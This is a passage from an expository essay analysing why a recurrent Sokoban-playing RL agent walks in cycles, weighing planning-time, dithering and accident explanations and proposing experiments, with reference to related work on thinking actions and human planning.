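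The two percentages have different denominators. The 75% compares the number of early cycles with and without six thinking steps. The 82% applies to all 13,702 cycles, including those in the middle of levels, and describes what happened after each replacement. For a two-step cycle, the agent had to avoid starting another one for only two steps. The blog post treats the result as confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan, but the agent might also have moved on after an accidental cycle.

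### Agents with a cheaper way to wait

The standard agent has no NOOP action, but the researchers also retrained agents with one that carried a smaller penalty than a move. These agents used NOOPs instead of cycles. The total number of cycle steps stayed about the same, if each NOOP counts as a one-step cycle.

This is some of the best evidence that training rewards the pauses themselves. If the agent walked in circles only because it had trouble finding its way, a NOOP would be unlikely to replace the walking so neatly. The stable total also fits the calculation of how many points a pause loses. In the example, the agent loses 0.90 points by pausing. Removing the step penalty would save 0.38 of them, but the agent would still lose 0.51 to the delay. Reducing the penalty for a NOOP therefore gives the agent less reason to pause longer than the size of the reduction suggests.

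However, once a level has become unsolvable, the best action is the one with the smallest penalty, so an agent should choose the NOOP until the time runs out. The standard agent already did something similar in one level that it had made unsolvable, where it mostly stayed in place, presumably by walking against a wall. NOOPs before the first push are therefore better evidence of thinking than NOOPs late in a failed level.

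*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) covers both the reason for pausing and this complication. Hanna and Corrado ask when an agent that learns from rewards alone will choose actions that change nothing outside itself. They start from a standard Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. They add a thought state τ and a set of thought actions, which change τ, leave s unchanged and earn no reward.

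Their first result is that an optimal agent never takes a thought action. If an agent took k thought actions before a useful move, the delay would multiply the value of everything that followed by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that made the same move immediately would do better, so the first agent wasn't optimal.

Thinking can still arise while an agent is learning. Let v(s, τ) be the reward the agent can expect with its present behaviour. An improvement step in learning will choose a thought action that leads to τ′ only if

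γ · v(s, τ′)

is greater than the value of every ordinary action available in (s, τ). This requires v(s, τ′) to be greater than v(s, τ), so the agent must already behave better in the new thought state. With a discount factor of 0.97, one thought must raise the expected reward by more than 3%, and four in a row by about 13%. The agent should stop thinking when the next thought no longer makes up for the delay.

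In the simplest example, the agent stands in a corridor of ten squares with the goal at one end. Before learning, it always walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of learning, it switches thought states and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer needs to switch when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never needs to, because it has learned to act correctly without thinking first.

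The DRC may never reach that last stage. The theorem assumes that the agent can learn any rule for choosing its moves, but DRC(3,3) has only nine layers to compute each move. If a level needs more computation than that, the agent can't learn to make the right move immediately, and pausing can remain useful no matter how long it trains. Hanna and Corrado leave the effect of limited capacity to future work.

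They also assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think only to postpone a penalty. Pacing doesn't offer this advantage in the standard game, where a step in a circle carries the same penalty as any other. A NOOP with a smaller penalty does, because it lets an agent that expects to fail lose points more slowly. The theory therefore doesn't apply directly to the retrained agents.

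The theory also treats thinking as an action that the agent selects. Hanna and Corrado contrast this with the DRC of Guez and colleagues, where thinking is the computation the network performs before each move. Pacing combines the two, because the DRC's network computes on every step, whatever the move, and the agent can choose a cycle of moves that leaves the game unchanged while it computes.

One of their experiments shows that ordinary moves can take the place of thoughts. They trained a network to wander between two corners of a 5×5 grid, with special actions that indicated which corner it was heading for. It then had to learn to visit one corner and then the other. The network that could still use the special actions learned this fastest. The one without them was slower but still learned, because certain sequences of moves had a similar effect. After two or three steps down, for example,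 it tended to continue to the bottom corner. The standard DRC and the agents with a NOOP seem to differ in a similar way, except that moves in Sokoban give the network time rather than selecting a learned habit, as they did in the grid.

### Undecided between two routes

Some cycles may have a simpler cause. The researchers built a small level with one box, one target and two equally good routes for the player. The agent walked three steps to the right, returned to the start, and then took the route on the left, wasting six steps, or 0.6 points. When the researchers changed its activations on the first step to favour one route, the agent followed that route without turning back.

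This looks more like dithering than a search for a better plan. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same network, suggests how it could happen. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network's plan almost at once, with similar strength. Connections between the direction channels then made each direction suppress the others, and the slightly stronger route became dominant within the first few steps. Removing these connections left both routes active.

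If the player has to move before the network has settled on one of two routes, it may follow one and then switch to the other. The resulting cycle would look much like a deliberate pause. The plan would be poor at first and improve as the network settled on a route. Thinking steps would remove the cycle, because the network could settle before the player moved. If thinking steps replaced the cycle, the player would often make the same moves afterwards.

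The NOOP agents are harder to explain by dithering alone. An agent undecided between left and right should still step left and then right, even if it has a NOOP. But training could teach it to wait when its plan is undecided, because waiting does less harm than starting in the wrong direction. Cycles may likewise have begun as dithering and persisted because they sometimes prevented a bad push, so the two explanations are compatible.

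The two explanations, pacing to gain time and dithering between directions, predict cycles in different levels. If the agent paces only to gain useful time, it should do so mostly in levels where a hasty move would be a serious mistake. If it dithers, it should also cycle in easy levels with two equally good routes. Dithering would also mean that weakening the connections the agent uses to choose between directions should increase the number of cycles, provided that it still plays well enough for a meaningful comparison.

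Other cycles may be accidents. Training gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choice of moves unpredictable, which encourages exploration, and some aimless steps may remain as a result. A quarter of the early cycles still occur when the agent is given six thinking steps, so accidents could account for at most about that share, unless thinking time also reduces accidents.

An agent can also repeat itself because its plan contains a mistake that more time doesn't correct. In one medium level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It places one, removes it to make room for the other, and starts again. This also returns the game to earlier states, but it isn't pacing because the agent is pushing boxes. The researchers say such cases are rare.

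### Whether the agent detects an unfinished plan

Training can reward pacing even if the agent has no signal that its plan is unfinished. The agent might follow a route whenever its network stores a clear direction for the player's square, and otherwise drift between nearby squares. It would then pace when its plan was incomplete, and the pacing would often help, but the network would not need to compare the plan with a complete one.

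The researchers looked for a more explicit signal by training a probe to tell from the agent's activations whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe's F1 score was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answers yes. The 12.8% baseline implies that the agent was in a cycle on about 7% of the steps tested. The researchers conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent whether it is pacing.

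That result is weak evidence about whether the agent detects an unfinished plan. A network could have a signal for "no complete route yet" that also occurs during ordinary walking, and that signal would poorly predict whether the agent was in a cycle. If the team left out the first five steps of each level, as it did for its plan probes, this probe was not trained on the steps in which most cycles begin.

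*Interpreting learned search* describes pacing as part of a strategy to get more computation when needed. But it also finds that the activations that determine which route is chosen don't encode route length. Shorter routes win because they connect to the target first. These activations therefore give no sign that the agent pauses based on the downside of extra steps. Training may have set this trade-off in advance.

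Bush and colleagues tested their agent on corridor levels with a tempting first push, and the results suggest that any signal of an unfinished plan is unreliable. An agent that detected its plan was unfinished should have paced for a few steps before pushing, but without thinking steps, their agent failed more than half of the levels with corridors of six squares or more. It may be worse at pacing than the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues, which trained for eight times as long, but that agent also makes hasty pushes in some medium levels.

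A more direct test would change the agent's plan and observe whether its pacing changes. The experimenter could write a complete route into the agent's activations at the start of a level where it normally paces. If an incomplete plan causes the pacing, this should prevent it, and erasing part of a finished plan should make the agent pace. Varying which part of the route is missing could show whether the agent responds to the whole plan or only to the squares around the player.

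### Whether pauses lengthen with the route

If the agent pauses until a front has covered the route, it should pause longer in levels with longer routes. No published study appears to have measured this. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give a histogram of cycle lengths on medium levels, but don't compare cycle length with solution length. They also found that levels with longer solutions tend to need more thinking steps, but the experimenters imposed those steps, so the finding doesn't show how long the agent pauses by itself.

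The comparison would need no new training, since the researchers have released their networks and the shortest solutions that A* found. As with imposed thinking steps, the longest box route would be a better measure than the total solution length. The experimenter should also record how far the player is from its first push, because pauses could vary a great deal among levels with equally long routes. If a plan takes eight steps to form, an agent that walks six steps to its first box needs to pause for only two, while an agent that starts beside the box needs to pause for all eight.

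The expected effect is also small. In the corridor levels, every four extra squares required about one more thinking step. If pauses followed the same rule, a route 16 squares longer would lengthen the pause by four steps. Cycles that return the player to the same square take an even number of steps, so most levels on an 8×8 board would have only a few possible pause lengths. The agents with a NOOP would give a finer measurement because they can wait for any number of steps.

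Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) made this comparison for people in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. They asked 94 people to find a hidden reward in a 4×4 maze, where anyone who left on one side re-entered on the opposite side. After finding the reward, participants were moved to a random square and had to return to the reward as often as possible within 20 seconds. In other rounds, the best path was marked, so participants didn't have to plan. The researchers used these rounds to estimate how much of each response time was spent on perceiving and moving, and counted the rest as thinking time.

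People thought longer when they were farther from the goal and before the first move of each new attempt. The correlation between thinking time and distance was 0.27, so distance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in thinking time. A plot of the DRC's pauses might show as much scatter even if route length affected them.

The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the task. At each point, a network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, or imagine a series of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. It then received the imagined moves as input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal. The trained networks chose to imagine moves in about 30% of their decisions, and more often when the goal was far away. They also did so more often in situations where people paused for longer (r = 0.19), and a correlation of 0.07 remained after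 the researchers accounted for distance.

Unlike the DRC, this network gained little from extra computation alone. It reached the goal in fewer steps when the researchers made it imagine up to 15 series of moves before setting off, but the improvement was much smaller when they ran the same number of iterations and withheld the results of the imagined moves. Its recurrent part is a set of 100 units with no grid structure, so it has no obvious way to spread a front across the maze. Its thinking time still grew with distance because it imagined routes more often, so longer pauses on longer routes aren't specific to wavefront computation.

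Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the moments at which the network thought, while keeping the total amount of thinking the same. The network collected fewer rewards, so it had learned to think when thinking helped. An experimenter could test the Sokoban agent in the same way, by moving the thinking steps that replace a cycle to an earlier or later point in the level and preventing the agent from pacing at the original point. If the agent paces when its plan most needs time, it should solve fewer levels after the change.

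Pause lengths are informative only if waiting is penalized. In recordings from rats in a similar maze, Jensen and colleagues found no relation between the distance to the goal and the time the rats spent at the previous reward. The rats had to eat and then wait for the next reward anyway, so they could plan without losing time. The DRC loses points whenever it paces, so it has a reason to keep its pauses short. Their lengths are therefore a better measure of the time it needs than they would be if pacing were not penalized.
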